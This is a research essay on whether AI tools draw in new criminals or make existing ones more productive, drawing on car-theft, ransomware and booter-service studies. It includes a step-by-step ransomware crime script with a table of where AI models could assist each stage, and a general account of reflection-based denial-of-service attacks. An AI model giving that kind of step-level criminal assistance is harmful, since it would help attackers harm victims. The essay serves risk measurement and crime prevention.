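# Does AI assistance create new offenders or make existing ones more productive?

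## Two ways a tool can increase crime

Criminals use artificial intelligence for much the same tasks as everyone else, such as writing, translating, coding and looking things up. A language model such as ChatGPT can draft phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords, and write or repair malicious code. Since these models reached the public in late 2022, security agencies, AI companies and researchers have tried to work out how they affect the amount of crime. AI might enable people to commit offences they could not have committed without it. Or it might add no new offenders but let existing ones target more victims.

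Official warnings tend to combine the two. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI "lowers the barrier for novice cyber criminals", which is a claim about newcomers. In May 2025 it expected AI to raise the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques. That sounds like a claim about existing offenders, but it concerns techniques and leaves open who uses them. In 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a statement on the subject. In its summary, the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in a single sentence that AI tools both enhance what existing groups do and lower the technical barrier to entry.

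### New entrants, escalation and productivity

The new-entrant effect occurs when more people commit an offence because they can now complete it. A wave of American car thefts that did not involve AI is an example. Most Kias and Hyundais built for the US market between 2011 and 2021 lacked an engine immobiliser, the device that keeps an engine from starting unless the right key is nearby. Teenagers in Milwaukee filmed themselves starting these cars with a screwdriver and a phone charger, and the videos went viral in June 2022. Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared thefts of these cars with thefts of other makes in 60 cities. Thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose from about 10 to about 75 a month in the average city, or some 64,000 extra thefts over 15 months. A teenager who stole a car for the first time after watching one of the videos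 is a new entrant to car theft.

Escalation is the part of the new-entrant effect that comes from people who already have a record of lesser offences. An example is someone who breaks car windows to take bags off the seats, sees the same video, and starts stealing the cars. Criminologists use "escalation" for any rise in seriousness over a criminal career, but here it covers only people who were unable to commit the more serious offence before.

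In the productivity effect, the same people commit more, faster or larger offences of a kind they could already complete. For example, an experienced car thief who buys a mechanic's diagnostic tool and uses it to drive off in seconds has gained only speed. In St. Louis Magazine's *Car thieves use mechanics’ tools to target vehicles* (2026), residents of one neighbourhood describe thieves without keys stealing cars about that quickly. Their accounts do not establish whether the thieves were experienced or were beginners who could not have stolen the cars without the tool.

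A lack of time can limit criminals even when they have plenty of targets. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, describes the two men behind the 2016 Uber breach. They had hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and it gave them more than 100,000 working logins. They ranked the organisations behind the logins by the popularity of their websites, went after Uber, and had used just one other set of credentials by the time they were arrested. A tool that worked through the rest of the list would have given the same two men many more victims without creating any new criminals.

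A capable offender is someone who can complete every step of a particular offence with whatever tools, services or accomplices they can get. The two men in the Uber case did not write the script themselves, but they were capable because they could pay someone who did. Capability is specific to an offence, so a petty fraudster who has passed bad cheques for ten years is a new entrant to intrusion when he learns to break into company networks.

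### The arithmetic

The number of completed offences in a year is a product:

offences = offenders × attempts per offender × success rate

Multiplying by the harm per offence gives the total harm. (The success rate is itself a product, of the chances of getting through each step of the crime.)

Suppose 1,000 offenders make 10 attempts a year each and succeed one time in five. They commit 2,000 offences. Several different changes could then follow the arrival of a new tool:

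| What changes | Offenders | Attempts each | Success rate | Offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2,000 |
| The same people try twice as often | 1,000 | 20 | 20% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 equally good newcomers join | 2,000 | 10 | 20% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 clumsy newcomers join, succeeding 5% of the time | 2,000 | 10 | 12.5% on average | 2,500 |
| The same people succeed more often | 1,000 | 10 | 25% | 2,500 |

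Clumsy newcomers are the realistic case, or at least the one most people worry about. They double the number of attempts but raise completed offences by only a quarter. The average success rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, even though the original 1,000 offenders succeed as often as before. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that defences had improved.

Newcomers can add even less to total harm than to the number of offences. If each offence by an experienced offender costs its victim $10,000 and each offence by a newcomer costs $1,000, the clumsy newcomers increase the number of offences by 25% but losses by only 2.5%.

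*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage, first for attackers with no useful AI and then for attackers with unrestricted access to it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. The baseline is the help they would have had anyway, such as web search, ready-made tools or a rented service.

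No single factor was the main cause of the modelled increase, which did not clearly favour weak or strong attackers. Attempts per attacker did not make the largest contribution in any scenario, partly because the estimators expected a busier attacker to run short of infrastructure and attract the police. The evidence is thin, since language models playing security experts supplied most of the estimates. Human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did. The "current" AI in the model also dates from autumn 2025, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

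Their model is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on how offences are defined. It has separate scenarios for ransomware against small firms and ransomware against large ones, to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims. An attacker who moves up is a new entrant, by way of escalation, if these count as two offences, but a more productive existing offender, now committing larger crimes, if ransomware counts as one. Either definition is acceptable, but analysts need to choose one before they start counting and keep to it.

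### Older versions of the same distinction

*Introduction: Studying Criminal Careers* (Blumstein et al., 1986) splits the crime rate into participation (d), the share of a population that commits crime, and frequency (λ), the number of crimes per active offender per year. Crimes per head (C) are the product of the two, C = λd. In the paper's example, a population of 100,000 has 1,000 crimes a year, which could come from ten criminals committing 100 crimes each or 100 criminals committing ten each. The new-entrant effect raises participation in a given offence, while the productivity effect raises the frequency, success rate or size of offences.

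Economists call these two ways the extensive and the intensive margin. Rollins describes the extensive margin of car theft as the number of individuals stealing cars and the intensive margin as the number of cars each one steals.

Separating the margins is simple with good enough records. *A formal decomposition of declining youth crime in Denmark* (Andersen, Anker and Andersen, 2016) uses registers that link every criminal charge to a person. Among 15-to-17-year-olds, charges fell from 67 per 1,000 in 2004 to 36 per 1,000 in 2013. The share with at least one charge fell from 3.8% to 2.1%, while the number of charges per charged teenager was 1.75 in both years. The paper apportions the fall by changing one margin while holding the other at its average. A drop of 1.75 percentage points in the share, at 1.75 charges each, accounts for 30.6 of the total fall of 30.7 charges per 1,000. So 99.6%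 of the decline came from fewer young people being charged at all.

Between 1996 and 2004, the charge rate barely moved, from 62 to 67 per 1,000 teenagers, because two opposite changes largely cancelled out. The share of teenagers facing a charge rose from 3.1% to 3.8%, while charges per charged teenager fell from 2.0 to 1.75.

### Why a count of attacks is not enough

Most figures on cybercrime are totals: attacks reported, malicious emails blocked, ransoms paid. The table above shows the trouble with them. A rise from 2,000 offences to 4,000 fits a doubling of offenders and a doubling of effort equally well. Some of the measures in use have the ambiguity built in. What Murray and colleagues call "volume uplift", for example, multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, so twice the attackers and twice the attempts yield the same figure. (They do also report the factors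 separately.)

Breaking theft totals down by type of car can identify the technique thieves used, but not how many people used it. Car thefts rose in both Milwaukee and Denver in late 2020, but according to USAFacts, a publisher of US government statistics, only Milwaukee's rise came from Kias and Hyundais. Their share of the city's stolen vehicles went from 6% in 2019 to 71% by April 2021. Similarly, the 23% drop in US vehicle thefts that Claims Journal's *NICB* (2025) reports for the first half of 2025 could mean fewer thieves or fewer thefts per thief.

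Four observations would be more useful, though each can mislead: the share of first-time offenders among the people police catch, the number of attacks per offender, the size of offending groups, and the mix of crude and skilled attacks.

If a tool draws in newcomers, more of the people arrested for an offence should have no history of that offence. Counting only people with no criminal record at all would miss petty fraudsters who had moved on to more serious crimes. Rollins found a pattern of this sort in the Kia case. Some cities had closer Facebook ties to Milwaukee, and their residents had probably seen more of the videos. After June 2022, arrests for car theft rose in those cities relative to the others by 27% among minors and by 33% among people aged 18 to 25, with no detectable change among those aged 31 to 35. Arrests for other major crimes did not change. Thefts of other makes did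 not fall, so established thieves had not simply switched to easier cars. However, youth is only a stand-in for inexperience, and the estimate for minors is noisy.

Arrests also over-represent beginners. Police departments in a dozen cities blamed the videos for part of a rise in juvenile arrests, but criminologists quoted in *‘Performance crime’ on TikTok and YouTube is driving up car thefts* (Lauer and Hadero, 2023) warned that inexperienced teenagers are more likely to get caught. Take the 1,000 experienced offenders and 1,000 clumsy newcomers again, and suppose that police catch 5% of the experienced offenders in a year and 15% of the newcomers. Newcomers then make up three quarters of the arrests, but only half of the offenders and a fifth of the completed offences. Rollins avoids this problem by comparing cities, because the bias affects both groups of cities equally unless beginners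 are easier to catch in well-connected ones. Researchers on AI and crime rarely have such a comparison. People arrested for the first time may also have committed crimes before.

Attacks per offender is the most direct of the four measures because it is frequency itself. It should rise under the productivity effect, and hold steady or fall when newcomers arrive who attack less often than existing offenders. But measuring it requires linking attacks to people, as the Danish registers do with charges. A company that stops an intrusion may learn which server the attack came from, but not who launched it or whether the same person attacked other firms.

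Smaller criminal groups can reflect either higher productivity or new offenders. If one person now does what used to take five, output per person has risen. But if the five split up and each works alone, the number of separate operations rises fivefold without any new criminals, and an agency that counts groups will report a surge in new offenders. A lone operator may also be someone who never had accomplices and could not find any. If AI replaces the missing partners, that person is a new entrant by the definition above.

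The mix of crude and skilled attacks is another sign. Unskilled newcomers fail often, so a surge of botched, generic attacks alongside a steady number of competent ones would suggest entry. In the worked example, the share of attempts that fail rises from 80% to 87.5%. AI may make this sign unreliable before the others. Mishcon de Reya warns that the old indicators of capability may no longer be a reliable way to classify attackers. A novice can use AI to write a phishing email without spelling mistakes, and an expert may be willing to send crude attacks in bulk if a machine does the sending. Working methods, such as what an attacker does when a step fails, are probably a better guide than polish, though outsiders seldom see them.

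### What depends on the answer

Blumstein and colleagues separated participation from frequency because the distinction helps in deciding how to reduce crime. Locking up offenders or supervising them closely is feasible and does a lot of good when a few people commit most of the crime. But when many people each commit a little, there are too many to lock up, and effort is better spent on keeping people from starting.

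New entrants may also have different motives. Professional car thieves want cars they can sell, but Rollins found no sign that the people drawn in by the videos went on to commit other crimes for gain, and thinks the reward was probably attention online. Such offenders may be easier to deter, since they have less invested in crime and fewer ways around an obstacle. They are also harder to anticipate, because police who monitor known offenders have no reason to watch them. Taking the tool away works only if the skill disappears with it. Hyundai worked with TikTok and other platforms to remove the theft videos, but Lauer and Hadero report that new ones kept appearing and more waves of thefts followed.

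Experienced offenders who become more productive are fewer than new offenders, and police may already know their names, but each may do much more damage. They pick better targets, fail less often, and know how to turn access or stolen goods into money. An agency that measures only how much a tool helps beginners would miss this harm, so it matters whether a safety threshold for an AI model refers to novices or experts.

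A new offender who continues into a second year counts as an existing offender from then on, and anything the tool then adds to that person's output is a productivity effect. Rollins expects some of the young men arrested for stealing Kias to keep offending, because a criminal record makes legal work harder to find and they have little legal work to lose.

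## Crime scripts and the steps of a ransomware attack

An analyst needs a list of the steps in a ransomware attack to judge who can carry one out and whether AI has enabled more people to do so. Criminologists call such a list a crime script.

### Cornish's proposal

Derek Cornish (1994), in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, took the idea of a script from cognitive science. In the 1970s, researchers using computers to simulate how people understand text suggested that people remember familiar events as scripts. The standard example is a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Someone who reads that a man ordered soup and later paid will assume that he ate it, because eating comes between ordering and paying in the script. Cornish argued that offenders have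 similar routines and that an analyst could write them down.

His purpose was to aid situational crime prevention, which tries to make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender's character. This approach depends on detailed knowledge of how people commit a particular crime, which was patchy in 1994. For instance, police who specialised in professional car theft might know a lot about how thieves disguise stolen cars, which helps police identify the cars, but much less about the stages where someone could have prevented the theft. Writing out the whole sequence reveals more places to intervene.

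Cornish used the same crime to show how flexible a script can be. Thieves who resell cars have to steal the car, hide it, disguise it, find a buyer and hand it over. With two ways of doing each of these five steps, there are 32 routes to the same result, though only a few will work well enough to become routine. *Love as Bait*, a review of research on online romance scams, calls such alternatives "equifinal actions". Using one's own skill, buying a tool, hiring an accomplice and using an AI model can all be equifinal.

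A beginner's crime script is sketchy, while an experienced offender's includes fallbacks for the things that usually go wrong. Cornish borrowed a psychological account of how beginners become experts, in which they first learn facts about a task ("knowing that") and then practise until they can perform it without much thought ("knowing how"). A chatbot that answers questions gives its user more of the first kind of knowledge. An AI agent that carries out a step can spare its user from needing the second, at least until something unexpected happens and the user has to decide what to do.

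### How researchers build a script

Analysts build crime scripts from court files, police records, interviews with offenders or victims, and open sources such as forum posts. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of a fraud in which offenders sell sexual images while posing as the person pictured, adds the computer infrastructure that offenders use. Analysts decide what the script is for, collect accounts of the crime, pull out who did what, with which tools and in which order, and arrange the result as a narrative, table or flowchart. Dehghanniri and Borrion, in *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method*, pieced this procedure together from 83 publications that described parts of it. Their last step is to evaluate the finished script, but none of the studies they reviewed explicitly dealt with it.

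Each kind of source has gaps. Court files may name accomplices and trace the money, but they cover only cases in which someone was caught. Forum posts include people who were never caught, but posters may exaggerate or keep their best methods to themselves. Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot (2024), in *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting*, built a phishing script from interviews with experts at a Dutch security company. The script contained a lot about the victims' data and very little about the offenders, probably because the experts spend their time investigating victims' systems.

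### From preparation to laundering

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt (2023), in *Your files have been encrypted*, wrote a crime script for attacks on organisations, using 44 court documents from Dutch and English-speaking countries and interviews with ten experts. Combining their findings with accounts from victims, investigators and incident responders gives about eight steps.

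In the first step, preparation, the groups that Matthijsse and colleagues describe put time, effort and money into malicious software and the infrastructure to run it, and they outsource parts of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Mapping Threat Actor Behavior in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2024), which follows cases from attack to cash-out, also identifies a "resourcing" phase. An offender no longer has to write the software, because in ransomware-as-a-service developers supply it and affiliates carry out the attacks. According to the NCSC's *Ransomware extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, this model has removed the need for advanced computing knowledge.

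Next, the attacker has to get into a victim's system, for example by tricking an employee or exploiting a security flaw. The experts whom Madarie and colleagues interviewed said that some intruders sell the access they gain instead of using it, so an offender can also buy access. But one compromised computer is rarely enough to extort a whole company. Keijzer's *Inside the world of ransomware part 2/3*, a blog post from an incident-response firm, describes a separate phase after the break-in, in which the attacker gains control of the wider network. The attacker then gains leverage by copying sensitive data, encrypting files or both.

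The remaining steps involve dealing with people and money. Attackers set deadlines, threaten to publish data, explain how to buy cryptocurrency and sometimes unlock one file to prove that they can. Some offer customer service. LockBit, a ransomware operation that began in 2019, worked from prepared texts. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025), which uses a leaked database from the operation's management panel, describes its manipulation of victims as "script-driven".

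The victim decides whether to pay. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, interviewed 33 Australians, most of whom had suffered attacks unrelated to their work. Only one spoke openly of having paid. Most distrusted the attackers, and many could restore enough of their files without the attackers' help. Businesses may be reluctant too. *Falling victim to ransomware*, a project summary from The Hague University of Applied Sciences (THUAS), reports an experiment in which 445 owners and managers of small and medium-sized Dutch firms considered a hypothetical attack. They were unlikely to pay, and whether they could afford the ransom seemed to make no difference. They were more likely to pay if they had no backup or if a security company advised them to pay.

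Finally, the attacker has to turn the ransom into money that is safe to spend. Matthijsse and colleagues point to cryptocurrency exchanges and to mixers, which pool coins from many users to hide where they came from.

An offender could fill each step in several ways:

| Step | Own skill | Ready-made tool | Hired service | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare software and servers | Programming | Bought ransomware | Rented ransomware | Writes and repairs code |
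| 2. Get into a system | Deception or hacking | Phishing and hacking tools | Access bought from an intruder | Drafts messages, looks for weaknesses |
| 3. Take control of the network | Experience of company networks | Helps, but needs an operator | A skilled partner | Advises, or does part of the work as an agent |
| 4. Copy valuable data | Judging what matters | Copies but does not choose | A skilled partner | Sorts and summarises files |
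| 5. Encrypt files | Little, if the software works | The ransomware itself | Part of the rental | Writes the software |
| 6. Make the demand and negotiate | Persuasion, languages | Prepared texts | Negotiators | Drafts, translates, replies |
| 7. Collect the payment | Some knowledge of cryptocurrency | Digital wallets | Someone to handle the payment | Gives instructions, but cannot make the victim pay |
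| 8. Launder the money | Contacts, discretion | Few that work alone | Mixers, exchanges, money mules | Explains methods, but supplies no accomplices |

Offenders had substitutes for skill at almost every step before AI, so a model adds less than it otherwise would. If rented software already encrypts files reliably, a model that can write such software adds little at step 5. AI probably helps least in the final steps, where the offender needs the victim to agree to pay or needs an accomplice's bank account. It may help a good deal in the middle steps, especially now that agents can carry out several technical steps in a row.

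### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has eight steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at any other. The chance of completing the attack is then the product of the eight chances. A novice who succeeds at each step half the time completes 0.5⁸ of attempts, or 0.4%. An expert who succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes 0.9⁸, or 43%.

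If AI raises the chance of success to 95% at five of the eight steps, the novice's rate becomes 0.95⁵ × 0.5³, or about 10%. If it does so at all eight, the rate is 0.95⁸, or 66%. A third person could be as weak as the novice at the five steps in the first case but as good as the expert at the other three.

| | Without AI | AI helps with five steps | AI helps with all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (50% at every step) | 0.4% | 10% | 66% |
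| Partly skilled (50% at five steps, 90% at three) | 2% | 56% | 66% |
| Expert (90% at every step) | 43% | 56% | 66% |

Help with five steps makes the novice about 25 times as likely to succeed, but nine in ten attempts still fail. Even perfect help with those five would raise the novice's chance of success to only 12.5%, which is the chance of getting through the other three. Partial help is most useful to people who can already do the remaining steps, so the partly skilled person gains 54 percentage points, while the expert gains 13.

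If AI covers the technical steps of a ransomware attack, the person who gains most is someone who knows how to frighten victims and move money but cannot break into a network. That person may not be a ransomware offender yet. Experienced fraudsters fit the description fairly well. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023), a review of fraud scripts, found that different kinds of fraud shared three elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting people to help and using money mules, who pass stolen money through their own accounts. A fraudster who uses AI to take up ransomware is escalating, whereas an expert who uses the same tool becomes more productive.

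Most of the increase also comes from the last few steps that AI helps with. In this example, help with any one step multiplies the novice's chance of success by 1.9. Help with the first step raises it from 0.4% to 0.7%, while help with the eighth raises it from 35% to 66%. AI could therefore improve several times with little visible effect on novices until only one or two difficult steps remained.

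A low success rate can still produce many offences if enough people try. If 1,000 novices make ten attempts each without AI, they complete 39 attacks, and 38 of the novices succeed at least once. With AI help at five steps, they complete 967 attacks, and 638 novices succeed at least once. If 100 experts also make ten attempts each, the same help raises their total from 430 attacks to 564. In this example, novices account for most of the increase, although each of their attempts is much more likely to fail than an expert's. This result assumes that novices keep trying, but someone who has failed nine times may well give up.

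### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The steps of a real attack are not independent. If half of a group of would-be offenders can do every step and the other half can do none, the group's average success rate at each step is 50%, the same as for the novice above, but half of the attempts succeed instead of 0.4%. Multiplying the averages for separate steps therefore does not reliably predict how often a group will complete the crime. Early choices also affect later steps. An attacker who picks a company with good backups may carry out every technical step perfectly and still not get paid.

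A failed step also doesn't have to end the attempt. If the novice gets a second try at every step, the chance of passing each one rises from 50% to 75%, and the completion rate rises from 0.4% to 10%. One retry per step therefore raises the completion rate as much as AI help with five steps. Some mistakes end the attempt because the victim notices. If half of all failures do so and the novice can retry after the rest without limit, the novice passes each step two times in three and completes 4% of attempts. AI might therefore help novices complete attacks by making retries quick and easy, even if it never made them more skilful.

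Madarie and colleagues suggest treating a script as a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each action to each possible next one. The model can include retries, dead ends and alternative routes. The probabilities would be hard to estimate from court files, which seldom record how many times an offender failed before succeeding.

The victim's decision whether to pay also limits what skill can achieve. If one victim in ten pays, an expert who succeeds 90% of the time at each of the other seven steps gets money from about 5% of attempts, and a flawless attacker from 10%. Some offenders skip the intrusion and bluff. Several of the people Voce and Morgan interviewed had received ransom messages that quoted an old password, apparently taken from a data breach at another organisation. The bluff needs hardly any technical skill, but these victims concluded that nobody had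 touched their computers, and typically deleted the message and changed their passwords.

### How many steps are there?

The number of steps in a crime script is partly the analyst's choice, and that choice can distort any calculation that multiplies success rates across steps. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, a four-step attack succeeds 6% of the time and a 16-step attack 0.002% of the time. Splitting one step into two should leave the overall chance unchanged, so each half would need a success rate of about 71%. An analyst who writes a more detailed script but keeps the 50% rate will make the same crime look much harder.

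Published scripts vary greatly in their number of steps. Cornish recommended a general template with nine parts, from preparation to exit. *From storytelling to scripting* (Borrion, Ekblom and colleagues, 2026) traces that number to a psychology experiment that needed ten scripts of equal length for everyday activities, including pitching a tent and riding a roller coaster. The experimenters found an earlier seven-part model too short and split one part into three. *An introduction to crime script analysis* (Bancroft, 2022) uses three broad phases for digital crime and lets the number of steps within them vary. The cybercrime scripts that Madarie and colleagues reviewed also use different terms for the same unit, including stage, phase, scene and step.

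Madarie and colleagues propose drawing scripts in the Unified Modelling Language, a set of standard diagrams from software engineering. One diagram shows the actions in order, with symbols for decisions and for actions that happen at the same time. Another shows the people, data, software, equipment and places involved, and how they are connected. The action diagram would suit ransomware well because it can show that an attacker may either break in or buy access, and that copying data and encrypting it are separate ways to gain leverage over the victim. A shared notation makes scripts easier to compare, but researchers must still decide how finely to divide each script into steps.

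Borrion and colleagues propose eight principles for dividing a crime into steps. Each step should move the crime from one clearly described situation to another, such as from an offender outside a house to the same offender inside it. Steps should follow in order, belong to only one larger stage, and leave no gaps, and similar stages should be broken down by similar rules. An analyst following these principles would not split the technical half of an attack into ten small actions while leaving "launder the money" as one. But the principles were designed for a single offender and a simple sequence, and have not been systematically tested. Ransomware attacks involve several participants, branches and repeated attempts, so some of the principles may need to change.

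### What a script leaves out

Like arrest figures, scripts based on court files overrepresent beginners, so they are least informative about the skills that keep people from being caught. Attacks that nobody reports are also unlikely to reach court. In a survey of 189 Dutch entrepreneurs who had suffered a ransomware attack, only about 18% had contacted the police, according to THUAS. Cases also take time, so the documents available to Matthijsse and colleagues by 2023 mostly describe attacks from before AI chatbots were widely used.

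A crime script also does not show how many people are held back by a single step. Taking control of a company network may be the hardest step in a ransomware attack, but there could be ten people or 100,000 who have the motive and every other skill and lack only that one. If there are ten, an AI model that performs the step perfectly will create at most ten new offenders, and nearly all of its effect on crime will come from people who were already attacking networks. One way to estimate the number is to look at what happened when someone began selling a step that would-be offenders could not do themselves.

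## Booters: attacks for customers without technical skill

Booters are paid services that handle every technical step of a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic knocks a target offline. The name comes from "booting" an opponent out of a game. Booters have existed since at least 2010, when British police arrested a 17-year-old who had apparently used one against an online game. Customers mostly use them against other people, although operators often call them "stressers" and present them as tools for testing one's own servers.

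### Who does which step

To launch an attack, a customer has to find a booter, register, pay and know the target's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection (Smirnova and Holt, 2024, *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers*). Getting the address comes closest to requiring technical skill, but people sell addresses too. Police accused a 21-year-old Australian of breaking into an online game's servers and selling players' addresses (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016, *Exploring the provision of online booter services*). He had allegedly received 880 payments.

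The booter's operator carries out the attack for the customer. Most of the booters Hutchings and Clayton studied relied on reflection, in which the operator's server sends small requests to other computers on the internet and forges the return address so that the replies go to the victim. A reply is often 10 to 20 times as large as the request, and if enough computers reply at once, a single server can overwhelm many victims.

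| Step | Who does it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Set up attack servers | Operator, or a larger booter that resells capacity | Renting and running servers |
| Find computers that will reflect traffic | Operator | Scanning the internet |
| Replace methods that stop working | Operator | Keeping up with defences |
| Run the website, payments and support | Operator | Web development, time, new payment accounts |
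| Choose a target and find its address | Customer | A motive, and perhaps a bought address |
| Pay and start the attack | Customer | A few dollars |

If a customer manages each of the four steps in Smirnova and Holt's list 95% of the time, 81% of attempts get as far as an attack. The novice in the earlier ransomware example, with eight steps and even odds at each, completed 0.4%. (A booter attack can still fail, because some sellers take the money and deliver nothing and some targets have specialist protection.)

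Hutchings and Clayton found 63 booter websites in 2014, run by perhaps 40 to 50 people, and got 13 responses to a survey of the operators. Nine of the ten who gave their age were between 16 and 24, and eight were students. Respondents spent an average of 112 hours a month maintaining their sites, with answers ranging from one hour to 400. Payments caused the most disruption, because PayPal kept closing their accounts, and one operator switched to a new PayPal email address every week. Seven of the ten who rated their own technical skills chose "advanced", but an operator could run a site with less skill. One had paid $40 for the code behind the website, and another had started by renting attack capacity from someone else.

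Renting attack power was common a few years later, when Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine booter providers for *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*. One provider said that 70% of the site's attack power came from other booters. About fifty booters were active at any time, but only the top ten launched attacks in significant numbers, and the market depended on a small group of people who managed servers. Many sellers were therefore, like their customers, paying others to do the technically difficult work.

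### Who the customers are

Booter attacks are cheap. The median price of a basic subscription in Hutchings and Clayton's sample was $4 for up to a month. Conference slides for *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), show a more recent price list. Prices run from $20 a month for one attack at a time, lasting up to five minutes, to $2,000 for a hundred simultaneous attacks of up to four hours each. The top plans are presumably for resellers or serious attackers.

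Most customers seem to be gamers. Hutchings and Clayton describe a leaked booter database that recorded 48,000 attacks on 11,000 victims in 52 days. Most of the booter's users were gamers who launched attacks of up to ten minutes, often against game servers. Other customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam. The providers Collier and colleagues interviewed in the 2021 study relied on many customers who bought a few attacks and then stopped.

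Few customers take precautions. For the full *Assessing the Aftermath* paper, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) logged visits to dozens of booter domains that police seized in 2022 and 2023. Only 2.3% of visits came through public proxies, which hide a user's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. The visitors may have been inexperienced, or they may have seen no need to hide, since many users did not think they were doing anything illegal.

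The number of customers is uncertain. According to Smirnova and Holt, Webstresser, once the largest booter, had 151,000 registered users and carried out some four million attacks in three years, or about 26 per account. The booter in the slides displayed 54,175 users and 5.2 million attacks, or about 95 per account. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, reports more than 550,000 users for NightmareStresser, which the US Justice Department seized in September 2026. These figures count accounts, and many people register without paying or use several sites. Attack totals can be just as uncertain. Greig mentions hundreds of attacks through NightmareStresser since 2022, while Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands.

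Even so, booters are close to a pure case of the new-entrant effect. Before they existed, people without technical skill could take part in a denial-of-service attack mainly by joining a crowd, as when the protest movement Anonymous had thousands of supporters direct traffic from their own computers at the same website. A booter lets one such person attack alone. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) mentions a British teenager who ran a service called Titaniumstresser and personally launched 594 attacks, while the service reportedly carried out 1.7 million. A few of its customers may have been able to attack without it, and it only saved them time and effort, but there is little sign that most could.

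### Do customers move on to worse crimes?

An FBI agent interviewed for Collier and colleagues' 2021 study called booters "a serious on-ramp to other criminal activity". Some of the operators in Hutchings and Clayton's survey had begun as customers. One used a booter, then opened one, and then opened two more after seeing the profits. Another later sent the researchers an advertisement for hacking Facebook accounts for at least $30 a job.

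These cases show that escalation happens, but none of these studies followed a group of customers over time to measure what share went on to other cybercrime. Going on to run a booter must be rare, because even if all of the 40 to 50 operators in 2014 had started as customers, they would have been a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of people who probably used such services. Customers could also have moved into fraud or hacking, which a survey of booter operators would miss.

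### Five years of attack data

In their 2019 paper, Collier and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed when police and others intervened. Their main data covered 2014 to 2019 and came from honeypots, which are computers that pose as the badly configured machines that booters use as reflectors. When a booter tries to bounce traffic off a honeypot, the honeypot records the victim's address. The researchers counted an attack when a honeypot received more than five packets aimed at the same victim, and considered the attack over after 15 minutes without another packet.

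Every week from November 2017, they also collected the running totals of attacks that booters display on their own websites. Operators have a motive to inflate these totals, so the researchers tested the figures for signs of fabrication and excluded one booter whose numbers were regularly multiples of 1,000. The two datasets correlated only moderately (0.47), but both showed sharp falls in attacks at the same times.

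The statistical model, a negative binomial regression, suits counts that vary a lot from week to week. It covers June 2016 to April 2019 and has the form:

log(expected attacks per week) = constant + trend + month + Easter + interventions

The trend was about 1% growth a week. The terms for the month and Easter matter because attacks rise in the school holidays. Each intervention term measures how far attacks fell below the number that the rest of the model predicts. The coefficient for the FBI operation of December 2018, for example, was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is 0.675, attacks were about 32% lower than expected. Five falls were statistically significant:

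| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS (December 2017) | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators (April 2018) | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of Mirai, software that hijacks devices for attacks (October 2018) | −40% | 8 weeks |
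| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues discount the large fall in attacks after the Mirai sentencing because other events may have disrupted the market at the time. The fall after the vDOS sentencing was brief, and several other court cases were not followed by a significant fall, so they conclude that sentencing does not consistently reduce attacks. Arrests alone also had little effect. In the 2021 study, they count 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of those campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, were not followed by a significant change.

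Closing many shopfronts at once worked better. HackForums was the main place to advertise and compare booters until its owner removed the booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. The 2018 operation took seven services offline immediately, and growth resumed only in March, when one of them came back under a similar name. The Webstresser seizure had a shorter effect, and attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled in the following weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led it.

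The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's prediction, then matched them to known events. Because there were more than a dozen events in the period, some matches could be coincidence, and the researchers are cautious about cause and effect. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. For example, the Webstresser arrests preceded clear falls in the US and several European countries but not in Russia, where operators and customers had less reason to fear extradition.

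### The advertising campaign

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

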